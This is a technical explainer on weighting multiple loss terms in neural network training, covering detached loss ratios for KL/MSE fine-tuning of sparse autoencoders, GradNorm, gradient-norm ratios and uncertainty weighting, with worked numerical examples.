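In *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) train one network on several tasks and use the same identity, that dividing a loss by its own detached value gives the same gradient as taking its logarithm. One of the methods they tested minimizes the geometric mean of the losses, which moves in the same direction as minimizing their product. The tasks were to label the objects in photographs of rooms, estimate depth, and estimate the angles of surfaces. With equal weights, the network's mean error on surface angles was 23.57 degrees, compared with 21.99 for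 a network trained on that task alone. Minimizing the geometric mean reduced the error to 22.71 degrees and slightly improved results on the other two tasks.

If KL divergence were proportional to MSE, α would never change, and the rule would amount to setting a fixed weight automatically. In practice they aren't proportional, and an SAE with a limited number of active latents eventually reaches a point where it can improve one loss only by worsening the other. Training can settle where reducing KL by 1% would raise MSE by 1%. There is no particular reason to think this tradeoff is the best one for interpretability. But the two losses mostly fall together, so the choice of tradeoff matters less than it would for reconstruction and sparsity.

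One danger is that the weight on the KL loss grows as that loss shrinks. If KL fell from 0.01 to 0.001 while MSE stayed at 2.0, α would rise from 200 to 2,000. *GradNorm* (2017) criticizes uncertainty weighting, which also makes weights inversely proportional to losses, because its weights tend to become too large too quickly. Karvonen's fine-tuning is less exposed to this problem because it is short and starts from a trained SAE, and because the limit on active latents keeps the KL divergence well above zero. Karvonen saw only minor fluctuations in α between batches.

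### Two mistakes that the total loss hides

If a programmer forgets to detach α, the weighted term becomes (MSE/KL) × KL = MSE for the gradient as well as for the value, so the SAE trains on MSE alone, although each step still runs the extra passes through the target model. (Because of the 10⁻⁸ in the denominator, a small KL gradient remains, about a millionth of the intended size when KL is 0.01.) The total loss for a given batch and SAE is the same with or without the detach, so the programmer can't detect the mistake from that value.

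*The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) shows how much a detach can matter. The attention mechanism of a language model compares vectors called queries and keys, and many models first divide each of these vectors by its size. The researchers detached this size for the queries in a 6-layer model with 17.65 million parameters, which changes the gradients but not what the model computes from a given set of parameters. After training, the test loss was 0.060 nats per token higher than without the detach. Karvonen's rule, by contrast, needs the detach to work.

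The second mistake is to judge a correctly programmed run by its total loss, which always equals the MSE. If KL in the example batch rose from 0.01 to 0.05, α would fall to 40 and the total would still be 2.0. A script that keeps the checkpoint with the lowest total would therefore select for MSE only. Logging the raw MSE and raw KL divergence separately avoids this problem. The KL curve also reveals a missing detach, because without it KL falls no faster than in ordinary MSE training.

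### Results of the fine-tuning

Karvonen tested the method on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Fine-tuning removed 20–50% of the rise in cross-entropy.

The main comparison was with end-to-end training, which used KL and MSE throughout, for 500 million tokens. The fine-tuned SAEs saw the same 500 million tokens but used KL for only the last 25 million. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, fine-tuning matched or beat end-to-end training with 40, 80 and 160 active latents, in about half the time. With 20 active latents, fine-tuning did worse and had not finished converging. With 160, training on MSE alone matched or slightly beat end-to-end training, though fine-tuning still helped. On Pythia-160M, Karvonen tested one setting, with 80 active latents out of about 16,000, and fine-tuning came out slightly ahead.

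The savings can be much larger in practice. Ordinary SAE training can stop running the target model at the layer of interest, and can store the activations, shuffle them and reuse them for several SAEs. End-to-end training can't do any of this, because the KL divergence requires complete texts, a complete forward pass through the model and a backward pass. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training could use up to 48 times as much compute to run the target model as ordinary training.

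Fine-tuning on KL alone gave nearly the same validation loss as fine-tuning on both terms, but a much higher MSE. The paper's main text describes the mixture as more effective, but on this evidence the MSE term kept the reconstruction close to the activation without making the model's predictions better or worse.

KL is a better training target than the rise in cross-entropy, which can become negative if the reconstruction improves the predictions. Such a reconstruction no longer reproduces what the original model does. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report reconstructions that lowered the cross-entropy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 0.20. Their method uses the actual next token to choose which layer to reconstruct, so some of the gain may come from access to that token.

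Much of the error that fine-tuning removed seems to have been simple. Karvonen fine-tuned the SAE with only a rank-2 adapter and still got more than half of the improvement. Adding a small layer after an unchanged SAE gave about 60% of it. Adding such a layer after full fine-tuning gave almost no further improvement, so the methods were probably correcting the same error.

Lower cross-entropy did not reliably make the latents more useful. Karvonen fine-tuned existing SAEs for 15 million tokens and scored them on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. Four of the tests work as follows:

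- Sparse probing checks whether a single latent can identify a concept.
- RAVEL checks whether editing latents can change one fact, such as which country a city is in, without changing related facts, such as the language spoken there.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) checks whether switching off selected latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether switching off the latents for a concept disables a probe for that concept.

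| SAE design | Better after fine-tuning | Worse after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Sparse probing, RAVEL | SCR, TPP |
| TopK | SCR, TPP | RAVEL, unlearning (removing knowledge by switching off latents) |

The changes were larger for the ReLU SAEs. Karvonen suggests that these had more room to improve because they started with worse reconstructions and were affected by shrinkage. For TopK, the changes were small and inconsistent, although the gains in SCR and TPP grew when Karvonen chose the best number of latents to switch off for each SAE. In the 500-million-token experiment, fine-tuning slightly lowered both scores.

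### Why end-to-end SAEs scored worse

The SAEs trained end to end had similar cross-entropy to the fine-tuned ones, but clearly lower scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP. They also did worse on feature absorption, which tests whether a latent for a general concept fails to activate when a more specific latent activates instead. Apparently the two methods found different latents that preserve the model's predictions about equally well.

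One of Karvonen's two explanations is that end-to-end SAEs are more faithful to the model's own computations, which may be more tangled than the concepts people test for. SAEBench rewards latents that match separate concepts, so a more faithful SAE could score lower.

The other explanation is that the training data was not shuffled. Each batch contained consecutive tokens from one or two texts, so its activations were closely related, which may harm what the SAE learns. Two details count against this explanation. When Karvonen fine-tuned TopK SAEs with 32 texts per batch instead of 2, the SAEBench scores barely changed, though that test did not cover full end-to-end training. And in the 500-million-token experiment, the SAEs trained on MSE received the tokens in the same unshuffled order, so unshuffled data can explain the difference only if it does more harm when the loss includes KL.

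The first explanation lacks direct support too. Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained only on KL learned different latents with each random seed, and these can't all be the model's own units of computation. Adding the error in later layers to the loss made the latents more consistent without making them less interpretable. Language models scored the latents, much as in Cui and colleagues' test. The scores were no different from those of ordinary SAEs at the same L0. At the same rise in cross-entropy, they were 0.08 higher in layer 2 and 0.10 higher in layer 6, with no clear difference in layer 10. These results don't necessarily conflict with those from RAVEL and SCR, because this test measures something else and the target model and losses were different.

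The lower cross-entropy may be useful for tracing how a model produces an answer, regardless of the SAEBench scores. Such analyses group everything the SAE failed to reconstruct into an "error node", which is often among the most important contributors to the answer. A better reconstruction leaves less in that node.

### The same rule on opposed terms

Nothing in the code prevents a researcher from scaling a sparsity penalty in the same way. The one-latent example, with reconstruction loss R = (1 − f)² and sparsity loss S = f, shows what would happen. With α = R/S, detached, the slope of 0.5 × (R + αS) is

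0.5 × [−2(1 − f) + (1 − f)²/f] = 0.5 × (1 − f)(1 − 3f)/f.

The slope is positive when f is below 1/3, so gradient descent lowers f. When f is between 1/3 and 1, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises f.

Starting from f = 0.2, R is 0.64 and α is 3.2. The penalty pushes f down with force 3.2, while the reconstruction term pushes it up with force 1.6. As f falls, α grows to 8.1 at f = 0.1 and about 18 at f = 0.05, and the latent ends up at zero. Starting from f = 0.5, α is 0.5 and the reconstruction term is stronger. The penalty weakens as the reconstruction improves, with α falling to 0.05 at f = 0.8, and f rises to 1, the value it would reach with no penalty. The forces balance at f = 1/3, but any small disturbance sends f toward 0 or 1. A fixed λ of 0.4 instead leads to f = 0.8 from any starting point.

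Training runs to f = 0 or f = 1 because the rule minimizes the product of the losses. Here that product is f(1 − f)², which is zero at both ends and highest at f = 1/3, the dividing point. The rule values equal percentage reductions equally, which works badly when the losses conflict, because a loss close to zero can keep halving while the other barely rises. Multiplying α by a constant c moves the dividing point to c/(c + 2), for example to 1/2 with c = 2, but training still runs to one end or the other.

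A real SAE might have a trade-off front that bends sharply enough for training to settle at an intermediate point. Even then, the shape of the front, rather than anyone's choice, would determine the result. Turning off every latent would still make the L1 penalty zero, and therefore the product zero, however bad the reconstruction.

The product of MSE and KL divergence would also be zero if either loss were zero. But a sparse SAE can't reduce either to zero, and bringing one close to zero usually lowers the other too. Karvonen applies the ratio only to these two terms. In the ReLU SAEs, the L1 penalty has its own weight.

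### Ratios frozen early in training

A ratio computed once and then frozen is a fixed weight, so it avoids the runaway behaviour. It scales one loss to match the other at the start of training, then lets their relative sizes change. For opposed terms, however, the result depends on the starting point. In the one-latent example, a frozen α leads to f = 1 − α/2, or to zero if α is 2 or more.

| Starting f | α at the start | Final f, α recomputed | Final f, α frozen |
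| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.63 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.975 |

The frozen ratio can settle between the extremes, but where it settles depends on how training happened to begin. To get a particular trade-off, a researcher still has to multiply the ratio by a tuned constant.

*Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (Olischläger, Jedhoff et al., 2026) includes such a constant. Its networks estimate the unknown quantities in a scientific model from data. One part compresses the data into a short summary, and a second turns the summary into a probability distribution over those quantities. Sometimes the summary omits a quantity, the second part learns to ignore the corresponding entries, and the first part then gets almost no gradient to correct them. An auxiliary loss trains some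 entries of the summary to predict the missing quantities directly.

The weight of this loss is the ratio of the two losses on the first batch of a new network, multiplied by a constant. The method worked about equally well with any constant from 1 to 16. One would expect the constant to matter little when the losses don't conflict, and here a more informative summary lowers both.

The main loss is the negative logarithm of a probability density, which can pass through zero and become negative during training, so the ratio uses absolute values. Freezing the ratio also prevents the weight of the auxiliary loss from shrinking to zero whenever the main loss passes through zero, as it would if the ratio were recomputed for every batch. That shrinkage would be unwarranted because zero has no special meaning for this loss. MSE and KL divergence don't have this problem, because zero means a perfect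 match for both.

*Querying Counterfactuals on Tissue Graphs with Supervised Disentanglement* (Moeed, Schrod and colleagues, 2026) averages the losses over the first epoch before freezing the ratios, because a single batch can be unrepresentative. Its model describes each cell in a tissue with two vectors, one for the kind of cell and one for the influence of its surroundings. The loss includes an opposed term, in which a second network tries to guess the cell's tissue region from the first vector and the main model lowers its own loss by making that network fail. Each auxiliary term also has an adjustable weight on top of its frozen ratio, and leaving these weights at 1 proved robust.

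*LDC-MTL* (2025), a method for training on several tasks, includes both approaches. One option divides each loss by its initial value, which the paper recommends when the losses are on fairly similar scales. The other takes the logarithm of a loss divided by its value at the start of the current epoch. The gradient of that logarithm is ∇L/L whatever the starting value was, so it weights percentage changes equally, as Karvonen's does, and the second option is not a frozen ratio.

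## Weights that equalize gradient norms

As the drug-screening network showed, a large loss can have a small gradient. Suppose a parameter θ is currently at 0.9 and the two loss terms are A = 10 + (1 − θ)² and B = 5θ. A is 10.01 and B is 4.5, but the slope of A is −0.2 and the slope of B is 5. A therefore makes up most of the total loss but has only a twenty-fifth of B's influence on θ. Using a detached loss ratio to scale B up to A's value would make this worse, because it would multiply B's slope by 2.2. The mismatch arises because the constant 10 raises A's value without changing its slope. Real losses contain such constants too. For example, cross-entropy on next-word prediction has a floor well above zero because no model can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

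The alternative is to measure each loss term's gradient and weight the terms so that their gradients have equal norms. The norm of a gradient is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### One update of GradNorm

Four researchers at the company Magic Leap presented GradNorm in 2018 for networks that learn several tasks at once, such as estimating depth and surface angles from the same photograph. The total loss is Σ wᵢLᵢ, with T terms and every weight wᵢ starting at 1. Each training step also updates the weights:

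1. Compute the norm of each weighted gradient, Gᵢ = ‖∇(wᵢLᵢ)‖, on one set of parameters, usually the last layer that all the tasks share. Call the average of these norms Ḡ.
2. Divide each loss by its value at the start of training to get the fraction that remains. Divide that fraction by the average fraction to get rᵢ. A term with rᵢ above 1 is learning more slowly than average.
3. Set a target norm for each term, Ḡ × rᵢ^α, where α is a constant that the researcher chooses.
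4. Take a gradient step on the weights alone to reduce Σ |Gᵢ − Ḡrᵢ^α|. The targets are detached, since otherwise the weights could drift toward zero.
5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to T, which keeps them from changing the overall learning rate.

With α = 0, every loss term has the same target gradient norm. A larger α gives larger targets to terms that train more slowly. Here is one update for two terms with α = 1.

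| | Term A | Term B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss at the start | 10 | 0.5 |
| Loss now | 4 | 0.4 |
| Fraction remaining | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| r | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Gradient norm, with weight 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Target norm | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| Weight after the update | 0.89 | 1.11 |

The average norm is 4 and the average fraction is 0.6. A is above its target, and each unit of weight adds 6 to its norm, so the slope for A's weight is 6. B is below its target, and the slope for its weight is −2. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.025, the value in *GradNorm*, changes the weights to 0.85 and 1.05. These add up to 1.9, and multiplying both by 2/1.9 to restore their sum to 2 gives 0.89 and 1.11.

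One update changes the norms only slightly, to 5.37 and 2.21. If the gradients stayed the same, the weights would settle near 0.29 and 1.71, where B's weighted gradient is twice as long as A's. With α = 0, the weights would settle near 0.5 and 1.5, and both weighted norms would be 3. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) points out that Lin and colleagues' dual-balancing method gives all the gradients the same norm at every step, rather than adjusting them gradually.

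In one of the *GradNorm* experiments, a network learned two tasks that differed mainly in the scale of their outputs, 1 for one and 100 for the other. With equal weights, the large-scale task kept the network from learning the small-scale one, and GradNorm corrected this by raising the small-scale task's weight. The best α was about 1.5 for the room photographs, where the tasks differed a lot, and the researchers used 0.12 for the artificial tasks. The method has trouble with a task that stops improving. In a test on photographs of faces, the networks always gave the most common answer for whether a person wore glasses. The loss for such a task stays high relative to its starting value while the others fall, so GradNorm tends to keep raising its weight to no effect.

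### A simpler ratio of two norms

For two terms and α = 0 there is a shortcut, which is to leave the first weight at 1 and set the second to

λ = ‖∇A‖ / (‖∇B‖ + δ),

detached, with a tiny δ to prevent division by zero. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used this rule to train VQGAN, an autoencoder that compresses an image into a grid of codes and rebuilds it. A is the reconstruction loss. B is an adversarial loss, which is low when the rebuilt image fools a second network, the discriminator, that is learning to tell rebuilt images from real ones. Because the discriminator keeps changing, the size of B's gradient does too. They measured both gradients at the decoder's last layer, with δ = 10⁻⁶.

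The rule is still used for image autoencoders, usually with a hand-set factor in front. *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation* (2026) multiplies the ratio by 0.5 for the adversarial loss and by 10 for the distillation loss, which trains the encoder on another network's outputs. An earlier autoencoder used a factor of 0.1 for the corresponding term. *AlphaVAE* (2025) also adds a coefficient. The ratio removes the units, but the factor still has to be tuned because it sets the length of one gradient relative to the other. *LiteVAE* (Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues, 2024) and *Epsilon-VAE* (2024) went back to a constant weight, and *Epsilon-VAE* found no benefit from the adaptive one.

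In *Keeping Score*, Shen and Kuusela (2026) applied the rule to neural ratio estimation. Their network takes data from a random process, such as the spread of an infection, and estimates how much more probable the data are under given parameter values than on average. They train it with binary cross-entropy to distinguish matched pairs of data and parameters from mismatched ones. For some processes, researchers can also calculate exactly how the log-probability changes with each parameter. A second loss then penalizes differences between these rates of change and those of the network's estimate.

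Only the second loss depends on the units of the parameters, so no single fixed weight suits every problem. Shen and Kuusela set the weight to the ratio of the gradient norms and came close to the best result from a search over 13 fixed weights. The true probability ratio minimizes both losses, so the two terms agree.

### Where to measure, and what it costs

Ordinary training runs one backward pass for the summed loss. Measuring each term's gradient norm requires a separate backward pass for each term, at least as far as the layer where the researcher measures the norms. GradNorm limits the extra computation by measuring at the last shared layer, which is close to the outputs, and this added about 5% to training time on one dataset. Shen and Kuusela measured over all the parameters, which requires complete passes, so they computed the ratio only once every 64 batches and used a weighted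 average of past ratios in between. Their whole method added 17–33% to the time per batch, including the time to compute the second loss.

The choice of layer at which the norms are equalized can matter more than the added computation. Sadat and colleagues found that the gradient norms of the two losses were further apart with the adaptive weight than with a constant one, even though the adaptive weight is meant to equalize them. One possible reason is that balancing the norms at one layer does little to ensure balance in the rest of the network.

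For a standard SAE, VQGAN's choice of the last decoder layer would be disastrous. The L1 penalty depends only on the strengths of the latents, which the encoder computes, so its gradient at the decoder is zero. The rule would then divide by δ alone. A reconstruction gradient with a norm of 0.1 would give the penalty a weight of 100,000, and training would switch off every latent. The researcher would have to measure at the encoder instead. (The version of the penalty that multiplies each strength by the length of its decoder direction does have a gradient there.)

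Measuring the gradient norms over the whole SAE avoids the division by zero but introduces a bias. The reconstruction gradient covers the encoder and the decoder, which have about the same number of parameters, while the L1 gradient covers only the encoder. If a typical entry has the same size in both gradients, the reconstruction gradient's norm is about √2 times as large because that gradient has about twice as many entries. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of parameters it covers removes this bias.

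Naseer, Azhar and Mahapatra (2026), in *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains*, ran into the same problem when comparing gradients in the language and image halves of an image-captioning model. The language half has more parameters, so gradients of equal size per parameter give a ratio of 1.37 between the norms, not 1. They then forced the two halves to have gradients of equal size per parameter at every step. This was the best of nine training methods on underwater photographs. On aerial photographs, it ranked fourth of the five methods that trained the whole model. The experiment had one loss and two groups of parameters, so it doesn't directly test loss weights, but it gives reason to doubt that balanced gradients are good in themselves.

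### How Adam changes the result

Most networks train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 therefore changes almost nothing. For the same reason, a constant weight has no lasting effect on parameters that only one term reaches. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues, 2023) derives this for task-specific layers. In a standard SAE, it applies to the decoder, which only the reconstruction loss reaches. The weights do matter in shared layers, unless each term has its own copy of Adam. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) notes that scaling the gradients is useless in that case.

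Adam also undoes a useful property of equal norms. Suppose both weighted gradients have length n, with an angle φ between them. A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η lowers each weighted loss by

ηn²(1 + cos φ),

so both terms improve by the same amount, unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. For example, gradients of (3, −4) and (0, 5) both have length 5 and add up to (3, 1). A plain step lowers both losses by 5η.

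If the gradients have been like this for a while, Adam divides the 3 by 3 and the 1 by 1, and steps along (1, 1) instead. The second loss still falls by 5η, but the first now rises by η. *MAdam* (Liu, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) describes this reversal in general and demonstrates it on a problem with two parameters. It also shows that Adam responds late to new weights, because its record of recent gradients, which covers roughly a thousand steps with the usual setting, still includes gradients computed with the old weights. In the paper's example, after the weights changed, the optimizer stalled near the best point for the old ones.

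It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *GradNorm* used Adam throughout and reports that the choice of optimizer made little difference.

### Opposed terms cancel

The improvement per step shrinks as the terms conflict more. Each weighted loss falls by ηn² when the angle between the gradients is 90 degrees, and the improvement approaches zero as the angle approaches 180 degrees.

At every point on a smooth trade-off front, ∇A = −λ∇B, so the angle between the two gradients is 180 degrees. Here λ equals ‖∇A‖/‖∇B‖, which is the weight the ratio rule computes. The rule therefore picks the λ for which the current point on the front is already optimal, and training stops at the first point of the front it reaches.

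In the one-latent example, the reconstruction loss R = (1 − f)² has a slope of −2(1 − f) and the sparsity loss S = f has a slope of 1. The ratio rule sets λ to 2(1 − f), and the total slope is

−2(1 − f) + 2(1 − f) × 1 = 0

for every f between 0 and 1. A latent that starts at 0.1 stays at 0.1, with 81% of the squared error uncorrected, and one that starts at 0.9 stays at 0.9. A detached ratio of the losses would have sent them to 0 and 1.

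Multiplying the ratio by a hand-set factor c, as the image autoencoders do, cannot hold training at a chosen compromise. The total slope becomes 2(1 − f)(c − 1), so the latent goes to zero with c = 1.01 and to 1 with c = 0.99, as if there were no penalty. The same problem occurs on any smooth front, where the summed gradient is (1 − c)∇A. A factor below 1 is equivalent to training on A alone, but more slowly, and a factor above 1 makes A worse.

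In real training, the gradients never cancel exactly because they vary slightly from batch to batch. Once their consistent parts have cancelled, mostly noise remains, and Adam enlarges it by dividing each step by the recent size of the gradient. An SAE trained this way would probably wander along the front instead of settling at one point.

*Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) tested several methods of balancing gradients on two opposed objectives, accuracy and sparsity. With or without normalization, every method except the paper's own ended above 98.67% sparsity, where accuracy had collapsed. Normalization raised one method's accuracy from 1% to 33%, but did little for the others or made them worse. The gradients conflicted little in these runs, so cancellation doesn't explain the failure. Only the paper's own method, which has an explicit setting for how much progress to require,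 let the researchers choose the sparsity, anywhere from 76% to 99%.

### What α does to opposed terms

With α above 0, GradNorm no longer makes the gradients equal everywhere on the front. The term with the larger fraction of its starting loss remaining gets the longer gradient. If that is R, the latent's strength f rises, which lowers R and raises S. If it is S, f falls. Provided that the weights keep up with their targets, training settles where both fractions are the same:

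(1 − f)² / (1 − f₀)² = f / f₀,

where f₀ is the starting strength. A latent that starts at 2, twice its correct strength, has R = 1 and S = 2. It ends at 0.5, where R = 0.25 and S = 0.5, a quarter of the starting value in each case.

This point is stable, unlike the resting points with α = 0, because GradNorm corrects any disturbance. But its location still depends on where the latent starts. A latent that starts between 0 and 1 is already on the Pareto front, where no change can lower both losses, so keeping the fractions equal means the latent stays where it started.

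*GradNorm* suggests replacing the starting loss with a theoretical value when the starting loss depends heavily on how the network was initialized. For R, a natural reference value is 1, the error with the latent off. For S, one could also use 1, the strength needed for perfect reconstruction. The condition then becomes (1 − f)² = f, which gives f ≈ 0.38 regardless of the starting point.

| Starting f | Final f, α = 0 | Final f, α = 1 | Final f, α = 1 with reference values of 1 |
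| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

A reference of 10 for S would give f = 0.73 instead. A fixed λ of 1.24 gives f = 0.38 and a fixed λ of 0.54 gives f = 0.73, so a researcher who picks the reference value is indirectly picking a sparsity weight.

### Gradient norms and sparse autoencoders

Gradient-norm weights seem rare, if used at all, in training SAEs, crosscoders and transcoders (which predict a layer's output from its input). *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) lists the common SAE objectives, none of which involves gradient norms: a fixed weight on L1, a hard limit on the number of active latents, a modified ReLU called JumpReLU, and KL divergence in place of the reconstruction error. Karvonen, who had to combine two losses on very different scales, matched the values of the losses rather than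 their gradient norms.

MSE and KL divergence would be the natural pair to try, since they mostly agree. Both losses act on the SAE through its reconstruction x̂, so a researcher could compare their gradients there with almost no extra computation. The gradient of the squared error at x̂ is 2(x̂ − x), and training on KL already requires a backward pass through the target model to x̂. If KL were exactly proportional to MSE, the ratio of gradients would equal the ratio of losses, and the result would match Karvonen's.

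Measuring gradient norms at the SAE's parameters could give a very different ratio. Karvonen's fine-tuning starts from an SAE that has already trained on MSE. The remaining error keeps the gradient at x̂ large, but near the end of MSE training, changing the parameters can barely reduce that error, so their average gradient is close to zero. The ratio would then give KL almost no weight just when fine-tuning is supposed to start using it. Noise between batches would keep the measured norm above zero, so the weight on KL would depend partly on the batch size.

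## Weights learned as noise estimates

Uncertainty weighting makes the loss weights trainable parameters, using a formula from statistics. Detached ratios and gradient norms set the weights from quantities measured during training. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) developed uncertainty weighting in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, for a network that labels each pixel of a street photograph (road, car, person), separates one object from the next, and estimates depth.

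### From a noise level to a weight

Suppose a network predicts f and the correct label is y. If the label equals the prediction plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the negative logarithm of the probability of y is, apart from a constant,

(y − f)²/(2σ²) + log σ.

The first part is the squared error L with a weight of 1/(2σ²). The second part is there because a wider bell curve has a lower peak. If the tasks have independent noise, their log-probabilities add up, so the total loss is

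Σ [Lᵢ/(2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ].

Gradient descent adjusts the network and the σs together. Each task has one σ, the same for every input. In practice, the trainable parameter is log σ², which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero.

Without the log term, training could lower the total loss by raising every σ, which would shrink all the weights to zero. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes how the error term and the log term change in opposite directions as σ changes. The error term goes to zero as σ grows, but the log term goes to infinity. If σ shrinks toward zero, the log term goes to minus infinity, but the error term goes to infinity unless the error is exactly zero.

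After 500 training steps on street scenes, the estimated variances were 0.60 for labels, 62.5 for separating objects and 13.5 for depth. Their inverses give weights in the ratio 23 : 0.22 : 1, which became 43 : 0.16 : 1 by the end of training. Part of this spread arises because σ depends on the units of each loss. In tests on small images, the predicted and true regions for the labels overlapped by 63.4% with the learned weights, compared with 50.1% with equal weights and 59.4% for a network that learned only the labels.

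### The log loss underneath

For a given L, the best σ is where the slope is zero:

−L/σ³ + 1/σ = 0, so σ² = L.

The best estimate of the noise variance is the loss. Substituting it into the formula gives ½ + ½ log L for each term, so the objective is half the sum of the log losses, plus a constant. Its gradient is ½ Σ ∇Lᵢ/Lᵢ, which has the same direction as the gradient from Karvonen's detached ratio. For the earlier batch with an MSE of 2.0 and a KL divergence of 0.01, uncertainty weighting at its optimum gives weights of 0.25 and 50, half the weights from the detached ratio.

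The difference in overall size matters if the loss has a third term with a fixed weight, such as an L1 penalty. Karvonen's rule keeps the weight on MSE at 0.5. Under uncertainty weighting, that weight rises from 0.25 to 1 when MSE falls from 2.0 to 0.5, so the L1 penalty's weight relative to the MSE weight falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

A hand-set coefficient inside a loss term has no effect at the optimum. *REFINE* (2026), which trains a model of trajectories, combines a reconstruction loss with a second loss, L, that has its own coefficient λ. The paper proves that the best learned weight for the second loss is 1/(λL). Multiplying this by λ gives an overall weight of 1/L, which doesn't depend on λ. To prioritize one loss over another, a researcher has to multiply the log term by the coefficient as well. With the best σ, c × [L/(2σ²) + log σ] becomes (c/2) log L plus a constant,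 so a 1% cut in that loss counts c times as much.

### How quickly the weights follow the losses

Since the best σ has a formula, there is no need to learn it. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, replace the learned weight with 1/L, detached and recomputed for every batch. (The exact formula has a different constant for each type of loss, which they drop.)

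They did this because learned weights can be slow to adjust. Kendall and colleagues found that σ settled within about 100 steps from a wide range of starting values. But when Kirchdorfer and colleagues trained on room photographs with two different sets of starting weights, the runs took about 100 of 400 epochs to reach similar weights. One likely reason is that the Adam optimizer changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. If σ² starts 10,000 times too small for its loss, log σ² has to rise by 9.2, which takes about 92,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001.

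Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested a mismatch of this size by multiplying the labelling loss by 10,000 and the depth loss by 0.1. With learned weights, their smallest network did 41.9% worse on average than networks trained on one task each, compared with 0.3% better without the scaling. With the closed-form weights, it did 2.5% better despite the scaling. Each scaled result comes from a single run, but the scaling should not affect the closed-form result because it cancels out.

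In both versions, a loss gains weight as it shrinks, which can also cause overfitting. In a test with 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, learned weights gave a share of 0.14 to whether the person wore a hat, compared with an equal share of 0.025. On baldness, the error on new photographs was lowest at epoch 5 and then rose while the training loss kept falling. The same could happen to a probe trained on few labelled examples.

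Kirchdorfer and colleagues' preferred remedy makes the weights proportional to exp(1/(L × T)) and scales them to add up to 1. A larger constant T makes them more equal. The remedy reduced the overfitting, but it makes the weights depend on units again. For the MSE of 2.0 and KL divergence of 0.01, T = 20 makes the weight on KL about 145 times the weight on MSE. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats reduces the ratio to about 31.

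### Which terms are observations

Squared reconstruction error fits the Gaussian assumption if we treat each entry of an activation as its reconstructed value plus noise. But a Gemma-2-2B activation has 2,304 entries, so its log-probability contains log σ 2,304 times. The usual formula includes it only once, which makes the weight on reconstruction 2,304 times smaller than it would be under the Gaussian assumption. Summing and averaging the squared errors give the same result, because σ² adapts to either.

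KL divergence fits noise-based weighting less well because it already consists of log-probabilities, which can be added to other log-probabilities with a weight of 1. For classification losses, Kendall and colleagues introduce σ by dividing the network's scores by σ² before converting them to probabilities, and their final formula is exact only at σ = 1.

The learned weight, 1/L, also depends on constants in the loss L that have no effect on its gradient. For example, the cross-entropy between the target model's original predictions and its predictions from the reconstruction is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the original predictions, which is constant. If the entropy is 2.5 nats and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, the learned weight is about 0.4 for cross-entropy and 100 for KL.

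The closest statistical counterpart to a sparsity penalty is a prior, an assumption made in advance that most strengths are near zero. There is no measured correct value of ‖h‖₁, and so no measurement noise to estimate. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds a prior to SAEs through a KL term on the latents. With a fixed variance, this term only gives a TopK SAE a squared penalty on the strengths, which still needs a weight. With random sampling, the noise changed which latents were in the top K and ruined the reconstruction.

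Applying uncertainty weighting to the penalty S adds ½ log S to the objective, a term with no lower limit. Suppose an SAE has a normalized reconstruction error R of 0.2 (an FVE of 0.8) and latent strengths that sum to S = 50. Switching off every latent raises R to 1, which adds ½ log 5, or 0.80, to the objective. But reducing S to 0.5 subtracts 2.30, and reducing it to 0.005 subtracts 4.61. The objective therefore always favors switching off every latent. For the same reason, the detached ratio could drive the latent to zero in the one-latent example.

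Gradual learning of σ delays the collapse but makes it hard to reverse. Once S is zero, only the log term acts on σ, so log σ² falls at a steady rate and the weight grows exponentially. When log σ² reaches −10, the weight is about 11,000, and it applies to the penalty on any latent that becomes active again.

### Keeping the log term above zero

*Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018) replaces the log term with log(1 + σ²), which can't be negative. *Transfer learning based physics-informed neural networks for solving inverse problems in engineering* (2022) uses the same replacement to keep the total loss from becoming negative.

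With L/(2σ²) + log(1 + σ²), the minimum over σ is approximately √(2L) for a small loss L, and zero when L is zero. This removes the infinite reward for switching off every latent, but the collapse can still happen. In the SAE example, the total is 4.84 with the latents on and 1.19 with them all off. The result depends on the units, because if the strengths added up to 0.1 instead of 50, the total with the latents on would be 1.01, which is lower than with them off. In the one-latent example, training still runs to 0 or 1, but the dividing point is about 0.28 instead of 1/3.

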